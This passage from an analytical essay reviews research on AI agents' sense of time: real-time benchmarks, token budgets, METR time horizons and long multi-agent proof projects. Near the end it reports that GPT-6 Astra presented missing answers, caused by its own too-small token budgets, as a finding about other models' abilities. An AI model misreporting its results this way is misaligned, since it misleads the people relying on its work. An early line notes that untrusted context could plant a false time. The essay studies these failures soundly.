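The run with times from other questions shows that the model used the hidden input. When the false time made another of the choices correct, the model picked that choice in about 90 percent of cases. A faulty clock would therefore produce confident mistakes. The researchers value the hidden channel mainly because they can set it to zero, shuffle it or check it independently of the text. They also mention security, because untrusted text in the context could include a false time.

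Written timestamps were still more accurate once the model was trained with them, though they were useless before that training. This small model needed training in using the time more than it needed a new way to receive it, which is evidence for a training gap and against an architectural barrier.

The skill did not generalize well. The model had seen usage quotas only in combination with other conditions, and its accuracy with the hidden clock fell to 51 percent on questions about a quota alone. A few lines of code answered every question in the benchmark correctly, and Siavoshian and colleagues say that code is the better choice for rules this simple.

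### Budgets of searches and tokens

Agents also face limits on tokens and tool calls, which are a useful comparison with time limits because a harness can count them exactly. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) allowed web-research agents up to 100 searches and 100 page visits per question. After each tool response, a simple tracker showed the agent how many of each it had used and how many remained.

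With an allowance of 100 uses per tool and no tracker, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped after about 14 searches and answered 12.6 percent of questions correctly on BrowseComp, a set of hard research questions. The tracker raised its score to 14.6 percent. That gain is modest given the variation between runs, but all three models improved on all three sets of questions. With the tracker and an allowance of only 10 uses per tool, Gemini scored 12.8 percent, about the same as without the tracker on an allowance of 100.

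The larger gains came from telling the agent what to do with the information. The full system, BATS, keeps a checklist of what the agent has tried and checks each proposed answer against the question. It continues, changes direction or starts again depending on how much of its allowance remains. It scored 24.6 percent with no extra training. A version that stopped at the first answer to pass its checks scored 18.7 percent. Much of the improvement therefore came from using the leftover allowance for new attempts.

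An agent also needs to recognise when its remaining budget will not be enough. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, working on tasks without a limit. They then replayed each run, stopping after every turn to tell the model how much it had used. The model had to give a range for how much more it would need or declare the task impossible. Most budgets were in tokens, though a warehouse simulation also included money, storage space and weeks.

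For a successful run that actually needed $R$ more, a range from $L$ to $U$ scored

$$S = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{U - L}{R}\right)$$

if $R$ fell within the range, and zero if it did not. If an agent needed 1,000 more tokens, a guess of 800 to 1,200 would score 0.6. A guess of 900 to 950 would score zero because it is wrong, and so would 0 to 2,000 because it is too vague to be useful.

In every combination of model and task, ranges were too low more often than too high. On runs that would eventually fail, the models still predicted success more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Stopping a run as soon as the model declared it impossible would still have saved 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

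Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these predictions for a box-pushing puzzle. Its accuracy at predicting whether it would succeed rose from 26 to about 90 percent. The ranges it predicted contained the right answer only 47 percent of the time, up from 10.5 percent. Trained models tested on a different task kept only 17 to 36 percent of their score on the original one. An exact count of past use therefore doesn't give an agent a good estimate of future use, and the same is likely true of seconds.

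### Matching the remedy to the failure

When a model lacks time information, a clock is the right fix and is usually enough, as Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found with their elapsed-time tool.

If an agent can see the time but ignores it, another timestamp is unlikely to help. Developers can detect this failure by changing only the time, as Siavoshian and colleagues did, and checking whether the agent behaves differently. Prompts that make the agent consider the time before each action can help, but the negotiation results show that the same prompt may help one model and harm another. Rewarding punctuality in training is more promising, as long as later training does not undo it.

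An agent that takes account of the time but uses it badly needs help with the decision. If an exact rule exists, ordinary software should apply it and give the model the result, such as "this appointment has passed". This also works for dates attached to stored memories. If the decision calls for judgement, such as whether to check a restaurant's waiting time again, the model needs examples of good decisions or feedback on its own decisions.

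Premise 4 of the argument against general intelligence is that clocks, timestamps and ordinary training do not give a model reliable judgement of time. That is often true of clocks and timestamps alone. But training aimed at timing has improved every small model in these experiments without a new kind of network, so much of the weakness seems to come from a lack of such training. The improvements were incomplete, however, and they were much smaller in the two experiments that tested them on a substantially different problem. Nobody has yet shown that a model trained to judge time on one kind of task will do so reliably on most others.

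## Can models act in a world that changes while they think?

Traffic, auctions and conversations carry on while an agent thinks, whereas a negotiating partner waits for the next message. The situation the agent reasoned about may have changed by the time it acts. Acting too late is a different problem from misjudging elapsed time. An agent may know that its next decision will take three seconds and that a car will arrive in two, and still get hit. An agent that always answers quickly may do well even if it has no idea how long anything takes.

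### The price of a slow answer

Lin and Wang (2026), in *StreamDecisionBench*, work out what delay costs when software keeps applying a model's latest decision until a newer one arrives. In one of their scenarios, a call centre's recorder must pause while a customer reads out card details, and a late answer leaves it running. Suppose the situation calls for $K$ new decisions over $H$ seconds, and a model gets them all right but delivers each one $L$ seconds late. If each decision arrives before the next one is due, the right decision is in force for a share of the time equal to

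$$A = 1 - \frac{KL}{H}$$

In a two-minute call with 20 decisions, a delay of 2 seconds brings this down to 67 percent.

Lin and Wang tested models on eight simulated scenarios in which new information arrived every 0.5 to 8 seconds. When delay was ignored, OpenAI's Astra made the right decision 99.9 percent of the time. When delay counted, its right decisions were in force only 49.5 percent of the time. Jev, a commercial model that specialises in quick decisions, was right only 62.4 percent of the time when delay was ignored. But because it answered in about 0.23 seconds, counting delay lowered its score only to 58.5 percent.

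Developers can trade accuracy for speed by using a smaller model or by running the same model with less precise numbers. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests both. Its method, FPX, starts with a model that calculates in 8-bit numbers and switches some of its layers to less precise 4-bit numbers. It measures how much each layer's output changes at 4 bits and switches the least affected layers first.

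FPX was tested in a stock-trading simulation and in the video game Street Fighter. The table shows a 14-billion-parameter model trading stocks and a 3-billion-parameter model playing Street Fighter against its own slower 16-bit version.

| Layers at 4 bits | Trading: delay | Trading: daily return | Fighting: delay | Fighting: matches won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 801 ms | 23.1% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
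| 20% | 713 ms | 26.5% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | – | – | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.9% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |

A small increase in speed helped in both cases, but beyond that the loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit. Street Fighter also accepts only about five actions a second, so answering in less than 200 milliseconds gives no advantage. In the trading test, a 7-billion-parameter model lost 3.3 percent in a day at its slowest setting and 12.9 percent when it ran faster at 8 bits, because the extra speed let it make bad trades sooner.

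The exact best settings are less certain. With 40 matches per pairing, win rates of 77.5 and 80 percent differ by one win. The trading results cover two stocks on one day, and the simulation gives faster agents better prices by design.

### One set of tasks, three clocks

A model that fails a live task may have chosen the wrong action or chosen the right one too late. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes by running the same 50 tasks under different clocks. Thirty are web tasks, such as winning a live auction without bidding more than $3,600, and 20 are games, such as steering a snake to eat five apples.

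The harness takes a screenshot every simulated second and adds a list of the items a model can click. The model replies with one action, such as a click, a key press or a wait. If new screenshots appear while it is still thinking, it receives only the latest one when it finishes.

Under the wall clock, the task runs in real time while the model thinks. Under the paused clock, the task freezes, so thinking costs nothing. The token clock moves the task forward by a fixed amount for each token the model generates, however fast or slow its servers are. If the model generates $n$ tokens, including its reasoning, before it acts, the delay in seconds is

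$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{\kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ is the number of tokens per simulated second. Tang and colleagues set it to 64 in their main tests.

In one example, Gemini 3.8 Flash played the board game Gomoku with a limit of 10 seconds for each move. Its reasoning mentioned the deadline, but it kept re-checking coordinates and generated 1,501 tokens before its first move. The game ran on the wall clock, and the decision took 12.52 seconds because Google's servers generated about 120 tokens a second. At 64 tokens a second, it would have taken $1501/64$, or about 23.5 seconds. Both times exceed the limit. Because the model's reasoning already mentioned the deadline, a reminder of the time remaining might not have helped.

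Tang and colleagues tested 12 models under the wall clock, most of them at both low and high reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra did best, completing at most 44 percent of tasks in any run. At high effort, it completed 36 percent of the tasks in all three runs. The same model usually worked to within a factor of 1.2 of a requested duration, so following a time request well does not ensure that a model can keep up with events.

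Six other models also ran under the paused and token clocks. At high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70 percent of tasks with the clock paused, 30 percent on the token clock and 14 percent on the wall clock. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 70, 34 and 24 percent. Both models could work out what to do in most tasks but usually could not do it in time.

More reasoning improved the results of all six models when the clock was paused, but had mixed effects when thinking took time. On the token clock, switching from low to high effort lowered Claude Opus 5's success rate from 44 to 30 percent and raised Kimi K3's from 24 to 36. On the wall clock, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 16 to 8 percent. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, because each task is worth 2 points and results vary between runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, for example, scored 6, 16 and 18 percent in three runs with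 the same settings.

To find out why models failed on the wall clock, the researchers had an agent running on GPT-6 Astra review the failed runs and choose one main cause for each. Of the 2,326 failures it could classify, it attributed 41 percent to real-time problems:

- In 19 percent, the model thought for too long.
- In 13 percent, it acted when it should have waited, or the reverse. In a driving game, Astra saw a gap in the road with clear pavement to the right, waited a second and crashed.
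- In 9 percent, it missed a change. In a cruise-booking task, Sol closed a cancelled departure, but an update reopened it. Sol received a screenshot showing this and moved on.

Another 16 percent of failures came from errors in operating the interface, such as clicking in the wrong place. About 21 percent were unfinished runs with no more specific cause, some of them caused by slow servers, so the 41 percent may understate the role of time. One of the models under test also served as the judge.

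Quick models made timing mistakes too. Jev answered in 0.47 seconds on average but completed at most 16 percent of tasks in a run, although the researchers could test it only on the web tasks. Jev and two other models without adjustable reasoning effort almost never failed by thinking for too long, but they acted or waited at the wrong moment in 26 percent of their failures, about twice the rate for all models.

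### People against agents

Tang and colleagues also recruited 27 people online, and five of them attempted each task. People completed 7.3 percent of the web tasks, compared with 52.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra at high effort. They completed 72.0 percent of the game tasks, while the best agent completed 31.7 percent. Weighted by the number of tasks, people completed about 33 percent overall, compared with 43 percent for Astra.

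People acted every 0.87 seconds on average and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds, which helps explain the game results. The agents also saw one still image a second, while people watched continuous movement. On the web tasks, people could read the instructions for as long as they liked before starting, but the researchers suggest that unfamiliar rules slowed them. Someone who did this work every day would probably do much better than a volunteer on a first attempt.

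It is more reasonable to expect a generally intelligent system to keep up in situations where most people can than in every fast-moving situation. The stricter requirement would rule out the people tested, who failed 93 percent of the web tasks. Current agents' results on the games count against them by the weaker standard, as would failing at driving or catching a ball.

However, the argument against general intelligence is about judging time reliably, which is a different ability from reacting quickly. An agent that solves 70 percent of the tasks when the world pauses while it thinks, and 14 percent when the world keeps changing, clearly has abilities that don't show up in the live test. Its slowness limits which jobs it can do, but doesn't show that it cannot plan or understand deadlines.

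### Running a fast process beside a slow one

A person driving on a motorway can stay in lane while working out which exit to take. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent called AgileThinker that divides its work in a similar way. One language model plans continuously. Near the end of each game step, a second model reads the latest game state and whatever the planner has written so far, then picks a move without waiting for the planner to finish.

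The researchers compared AgileThinker with an agent that only reacted and one that only planned. All three used DeepSeek models and played Freeway (crossing a busy road), Snake and Overcooked (cooking with a partner). Each game advanced after a set number of tokens, whether or not the agent had chosen a move. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

The reactive agent struggled with difficult games, and its average score fell from 0.89 on easy levels to 0.15 on hard ones, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. Under time pressure, the planning agent did worse. Its score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 when the researchers cut the time per step from 32,000 tokens to 4,000, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. In one game of Snake, the snake crashed into a wall while the planning agent was still reasoning about an old position.

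AgileThinker also won when the researchers measured time in seconds, scoring 0.88 in Freeway compared with 0.24 for the reactive agent and 0.12 for the planner. But each game step lasted six minutes, because 8,000 tokens took about that long to generate. The experiment supports running the two processes together, but only at a pace far slower than people play these games.

Lin and Wang found a similar benefit at much shorter delays when a slower model corrected a faster one. The decision in force was right 62 percent of the time when the fast model Kev27B worked alone, and 67 percent when Terra, another OpenAI model, corrected it. Their best pairing, Perplexity Decider with corrections from Astra, reached 69 percent, higher than any single model. The gain depended on a fast model with fairly good judgement and a suitable rule for choosing between the two models' answers.

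Both designs need someone to decide in advance how the fast and slow parts share the work. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead trained a single model to choose when to think and when to act. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on the games Frogger and Snake. During training, the games continued while the model reasoned, adding new positions to its context. The time between game steps started at 1,600 tokens and gradually shrank.

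The table compares three ways of training the same model. The task, which the model had not seen in training, was to cross a busy road and return in Frogger.

| Training | Won, 400 tokens per step | Won, 50 tokens per step | Failures at 50 tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for each move | 49% | 0% | 100% too slow |
| Fixed reasoning limit per move | 97% | 24% | 76% wrong move |
| Game keeps moving | 95% | 69% | 19% too slow, 12% wrong move |

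The model that had practised in a game that paused while it thought made no wrong moves, but a car always hit it before it finished. With a fixed reasoning limit, it always moved in time but often moved into a car. Practising in a game that kept moving while it thought reduced both kinds of failure.

Schneider and colleagues also tested a version of AgileThinker built on their small model. It earned 18 percent of the available reward on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 83 percent for their own method. But they limited it to 400 tokens per step, and Wen and colleagues had designed it for thousands.

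These results are further evidence of a training gap, since practice alone improved a standard model. But they come from one small model in two simple games, with time measured in tokens. Gradually increasing the speed also requires control over how fast the world moves, which developers don't have outside a simulator.

### Models that listen while they speak

Streaming models, such as the one Thinking Machines built around micro-turns, reduce a different delay by starting work before a message is complete. The company argues that interaction must be part of the model itself, because separate components such as turn detectors will fall behind as models improve. Like AgileThinker, its system pairs a fast model with a slower one. In related work, *RUBATO* (2026) gives a full-duplex model separate clocks for thinking and speaking.

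Thinking Machines says its model has "a direct sense of elapsed time", and the model's score on the company's own TimeSpeak test gives that claim some support. Outside researchers had little chance to check it in the first months. *Built-In Conversational Interactivity*, an article on the system, reported that it was still in testing and due for release later in 2026. In July, Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), which announced a different model, still said the company had "previewed" the system.

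*InteractionBench* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven other voice systems, including OpenAI's GPT-Live and Google's Gemini Live. In one task, the system had to correct a user's grammar between 50 and 300 milliseconds after the wrong word, while the user was still talking. No system did this. In another task, the system had to respond when a particular word came up in a list. The researchers first set the same time limit for this task, but dropped it because even correct responses came seconds after the word and every system scored zero.

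The grammar limit is very strict, and the researchers do not report how people would do. People often manage such timing in conversation by anticipating. Listeners typically start to reply 151 milliseconds before the other person has finished, according to a finding cited by He and colleagues. Predicting what will have happened by the time an action takes effect depends partly on a world model.

Delays can also make a system's timing look better than it is. GPT-Live scored 86 percent for conversational timing when the researchers measured from the user's end, but only 56 percent after they removed about 1.5 seconds of network delay. The model probably often began speaking too early, during a pause or before the user had finished, and the delay moved its reply to a more suitable moment.

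Chang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Time*, found that nearly all the spoken models they tested did much worse when they had to keep a tempo or speak in time with someone. Ordinary turn-taking is much easier for current systems. GPT-Live-1 scores 97.3 percent on a standard test of it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. A high score for smooth conversation is therefore weak evidence that a system can speak at a set moment.

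Voice models have the same trade-off between speed and quality as other agents. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Deepslate Opal started speaking after 0.44 seconds and had an overall quality score of 62.1 percent, while GPT-Realtime-2 at high effort took 2.33 seconds and scored 77.2 percent. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, GPT-Realtime-2 could start in 1.12 seconds at its lowest effort, but conversation benefits from delays under half a second.

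Streaming alone did not make models good at live tasks in Realtime-Bench either. On the token clock, both streaming models in the comparison did worse than all four ordinary ones, at both low and high effort. Some of the streaming models' success on the wall clock may therefore come from fast servers rather than better decisions under time pressure.

### How much would faster hardware help?

Realtime-Bench's paused clock freezes the task while a model thinks. Even an infinitely fast computer could help little more than this, so the paused-clock results give a rough upper limit on what faster hardware could achieve. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model completed at low reasoning effort. The wall-clock figures come from the first of three runs.

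| Model | Wall clock | 32 tokens a second | 64 tokens a second | 128 tokens a second | Paused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 18 | 30 | 44 | 56 | 62 |
| Kimi K3 | 18 | 22 | 24 | 58 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28 | 56 | 54 | 58 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 | 26 | 34 | 32 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 6 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 16 | 8 | 22 | 18 | 16 |

Claude Opus 5 failed 82 percent of tasks in real time and 38 percent with the clock paused, so removing all delay eliminated 54 percent of its failures. Pausing the clock eliminated 31 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and none of GPT-Realtime-2's. At high effort, where models spend more time thinking, it eliminated 65 percent of failures for Claude, 61 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 54 percent for Sol. Faster hardware alone would therefore remove at most about two thirds of the failures, and for some models almost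 none. The researchers did not run GPT-6 Astra with the clock paused, so how much faster hardware could help it is unknown.

Generating tokens faster might not be enough to reach these limits. Gemini 3.8 Flash did almost as well at 32 tokens a second as with the clock paused. It did only half as well on the wall clock, although its servers generated about 120 tokens a second in the Gomoku game. Much of the delay probably came from something other than token generation, such as network traffic, queues or screenshot processing, and faster chips would shorten only some of that.

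In the Gomoku game, a server 30 percent faster would have delivered Gemini's first move in time. Cutting its reasoning by a quarter would probably also have been enough, without new hardware. Where agents compete, as in trading, a faster computer helps only until the other side has one too.

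## Does weak timing stop models from finishing long tasks?

In most office and research work, an agent can think for ten seconds longer without harm. Long projects make other demands on its handling of time, such as dealing with late deliveries, approaching deadlines and plans that go out of date within days. In 2026 models completed some very long projects, including one in which the agents' own estimates of how long the work would take were wildly wrong. This seems to conflict with premise 2 of the argument against general intelligence, which is that managing long activities requires reliable judgement of time. If that were true, models that badly misjudge durations should fail at long projects.

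### Three lengths of one job

The length of a task can mean three things. Human working time is how long a skilled person would spend on the task. The agent's running time is how long the agent takes. Calendar span is the time from the first step to the last, including any waiting for other people.

Suppose a homeowner asks an AI agent to get planning permission for an extension. A professional might spend six hours on the drawings and forms, and the agent 20 minutes. The council then takes eight weeks to decide, and halfway through it sends a question that the applicant must answer within 14 days. The length of this task could mean the professional's working time, the agent's working time or the time until the council decides.

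The agent needs almost no sense of time to fill in the forms, but it needs some grasp of the calendar to answer the council's question before the 14 days run out. Premise 2 is therefore most plausible for tasks that stretch over many calendar days. The best-known measurements of long tasks, however, measure length in human working time.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the method and defined a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

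1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
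3. It runs the agent on each task six times, with a limit on tokens and time.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve is logistic, an S-shape that falls from near 1 for very short tasks toward 0 for very long ones. It can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human working time, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half. The fit uses the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from ten to twenty.

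According to METR (2026), the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year instead of threefold. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

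The exact number of hours is much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks METR used at the time took people eight hours or more, and the human times for these long tasks were more often guesses. METR has since added longer tasks.

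*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a re-analysis by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much the results depend on the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But if METR's human testers were systematically fast or slow by as much as individual testers differ from one another, all the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3, and the 27-hour figure could be as low as about 12 hours or as high as about 62.

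Multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor does not always make it harder for models by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaced the logistic curve's straight-line assumption with a flexible one and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

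### What a 27-hour horizon implies about reliability

An employer would want better odds than one in two. The simplest way to convert a 50 percent horizon into a more demanding one is to assume that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of human work. With a horizon of 27 hours, the chance of surviving $t$ hours is then

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/27}$$

An agent that completes half of all 27-hour tasks would have a 2.5 percent risk of failing per hour. Setting $S(t)$ to 0.8 gives $t = 27 \times \log_2 1.25$, or about 8.7 hours, so the agent would complete four fifths of tasks that take a person that long.

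METR's 80 percent figures for earlier models suggest this is too optimistic. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, gives METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Constant risk would give 44 minutes at 80 percent. OpenAI's older model o3 had a 50 percent horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, which implies about 30 minutes at 80 percent under constant risk, but METR measured 20. If the newest models had the same ratio between the two horizons as GPT-5, a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent would correspond to about 5 hours at 80 percent.

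GPT-5 failed more short tasks than a constant risk of failure predicts, but the same fitted curve predicts that it would also succeed at more long ones. Its two horizons imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8. For a task of about nine hours, which is four times its 50 percent horizon, the curve predicts a 24 percent chance of success, while constant risk predicts only 6 percent.

This pattern bears on premise 2. Task length only loosely predicted which tasks GPT-5 failed. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length would have predicted failure better if agents failed mainly because they gradually lost track of where they were in a task. Something other than length made the difference, most likely what each task required the model to know or work out.

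### A measure of difficulty

The time horizon does not test whether a model has any awareness of time. An agent could finish a two-hour task, report that it had taken ten days, and still get full marks. METR doesn't publish how long agents take, because that varies so much with the provider and the harness. It says only that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

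METR also designs its tasks to be self-contained, with all the necessary information supplied at the start. An agent doesn't have to wait for a supplier or follow up with a colleague, so the calendar time is no longer than the running time. The tasks do require the agent to keep track of many steps that depend on each other. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that can be understood only by remembering what has already failed.

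The growth of the horizon from one hour to 27 hours is good evidence that agents can now do more than a working day's worth of dependent technical steps, even though recent agents' forecasts of their own running time are typically off by a factor of about three. Premise 2 therefore looks false for this kind of work.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

Timing should matter more in larger projects, because somebody has to decide what to do next, and estimates of duration normally guide that decision. In August 2026, a team of AI agents at Anthropic wrote a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents had to rewrite the whole argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Mathematicians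 expected the job to take years. According to Anthropic, dozens of agents running on its model Claude did it in 11 days.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account with excerpts from the agents' reasoning, records several of their time estimates.

| Part of the proof | Agents' estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining argument for Mazur's theorem, morning of day 5 | 1–3 weeks | Done at about 9:40 that evening |
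| The same, revised at about 3:30 pm | Days to about a week | Done about six hours later |
| A step in the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, day 10 | Weeks | 2 hours 16 minutes |
| Ribet's level-lowering theorem, as rated on day 4 | Months | Done within seven days |

If "weeks" means at least two, the estimate for the step on day 10 was too long by a factor of about 150. The typical errors in the AgentTime forecasts were all far smaller. The agents probably based these estimates on how long such mathematics takes people. But the agent that finished the step had misjudged how much work was left as well as how fast it worked. It explained that a proof it had written two days earlier "already contained the hard representation theory in disguise".

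Not every estimate was too long. One agent had estimated that a lemma would take a few days, but on day 4 another noticed that its proof depended on Ribet's theorem, for which the project's estimate was months. The excerpts are also a biased sample, because Claude chose most of them for being important or striking, and badly wrong estimates are more striking than roughly correct ones.

The same agents handled clock readings competently. One worked out from two timestamps that a branch of the proof had closed less than three hours after a reviewer found a false statement in it. Another decided to check the status of the final theorem every ten seconds for the next few minutes. AgentTime found the same combination in single agents, which read time cues well but forecast badly.

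The poor forecasts did little harm because the project's order of work did not depend on them. The agents used a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of theorem statements and links each proof to the statements it relies on. An agent could see which statements were still open and which further proofs they would make possible. Whether a theorem was ready to prove did not depend on how long the proof would take. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher who led the effort, occasionally set priorities, for instance by asking the agents to push Mazur's theorem "to be done soon", but there was no reported deadline.

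Several attempts failed before the switch to Prove2Me. After some early successes, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They lacked a shared record of which theorems the other agents had proved, and a clock would not have provided one. Once they had that record, agents with the same poor sense of duration finished the project.

Lean dealt with reliability. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems. If each had an independent 99.99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be

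$$0.9999^{29511} \approx 0.05$$

and a single wrong one might bring down everything built on it. Because Lean rejects a faulty proof at once, a mistake cost the agents another attempt and left the rest of the project standing. Lean can't tell whether a statement is worth proving or was true to begin with, so other agents usually reviewed each statement before anyone worked on it. On the last morning one reviewer passed a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample before anybody had tried to prove it.

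### Eighty-eight hours on Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's largest reported run was shorter and used far more agents at once. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents settled a question about the equations of fluid motion that had been open for about 90 years. They proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of roughly 10,000 agents working at once found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

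If all 10,000 agents had worked throughout, they would have put in 880,000 hours in total, or about a century. The run is therefore weaker evidence of how long one agent can stay on course than the 88-hour figure suggests. It shows that agents can do a great deal of work in a few days when they can share results.

People made most of the decisions in this project that required a sense of timing. OpenAI's staff started groups of agents on every open Millennium Prize problem, famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, and on some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. The staff concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems. They switched the agents to a better version of the model when one became available. "After some time", in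 OpenAI's words, they pooled the most useful ideas from the different groups and passed them on as new prompts.

Garikaparthi argued that a manager agent needs duration estimates for choices like deciding when a line of work has gone on long enough. OpenAI's agents did not have to make that decision for the project as a whole, so we can't tell from the run whether they could have. The run is also weak evidence of how often such efforts succeed, because OpenAI chose to publish a success, and more than half of the 300 billion tokens its agents wrote went to other problems.

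### Failures in a simulated shop

Vending-Bench (2025) is the clearest case of a long task going wrong over time. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs had agents run a simulated vending-machine business, where they ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee over many simulated days. Each step was easy, but every model had some runs that collapsed. Backlund and Petersson traced the collapses to misread delivery schedules, forgotten orders, and loops of irrelevant behaviour from which the agents rarely recovered.

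In one run, an agent concluded too early that its orders had arrived, and tried to stock the machine with goods that weren't there. A clock would not fix this mistake about time, since the agent could already find out the date. It treated an expected delivery as a completed one, where a shopkeeper would have checked the storeroom. The assistants that Su and colleagues tested made much the same error when they assumed that a user had attended a medical appointment because its date had passed.

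Forgetting an order is a memory failure, though perhaps not one caused by the context window, since Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when a run collapsed and when the window filled. The loops are a failure to recover from mistakes. Real deliveries also arrive late, and a business survives if the owner notices the problem and tries again the next day. The agents in these runs let a small error about a date ruin the business, so better timing would have removed one trigger but left the larger weakness. The models also predate the sharp rise in time horizons.

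### Failures at real work

More recent evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI, which gives models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results as it would an employee's. A score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65 percent.

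In the next round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks.

In one of the October failures, GPT-6 Astra designed a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22 percent of the runs ended without an answer. Coding agents had shown the same bias when they underestimated how many tokens their own work would take. Astra then made a worse mistake by presenting the missing answers as a finding about what the models could do. A better estimate would have prevented the missing answers, but only judgement could have prevented Astra from misinterpreting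 them, because a researcher should suspect the set-up when a fifth of the runs come back empty.

Most of the other failures had nothing to do with time. Fable 5.1 produced a graph too cluttered to read, even after being shown many examples of Epoch's style. In the November research tasks, models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the most important results. They also tended to rely on their first attempt. More time would help only if they could tell that the first attempt was weak, and Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. In AgentTime, too, agents that worked much longer on request usually scored no higher.

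METR found a similar weakness on tasks without checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither job is especially long, but as with Epoch's harder tasks, no program can check whether the agent's answer is good. Lean, by contrast, checked the Fermat agents' work thousands of times a day.

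### Which long activities need good timing?

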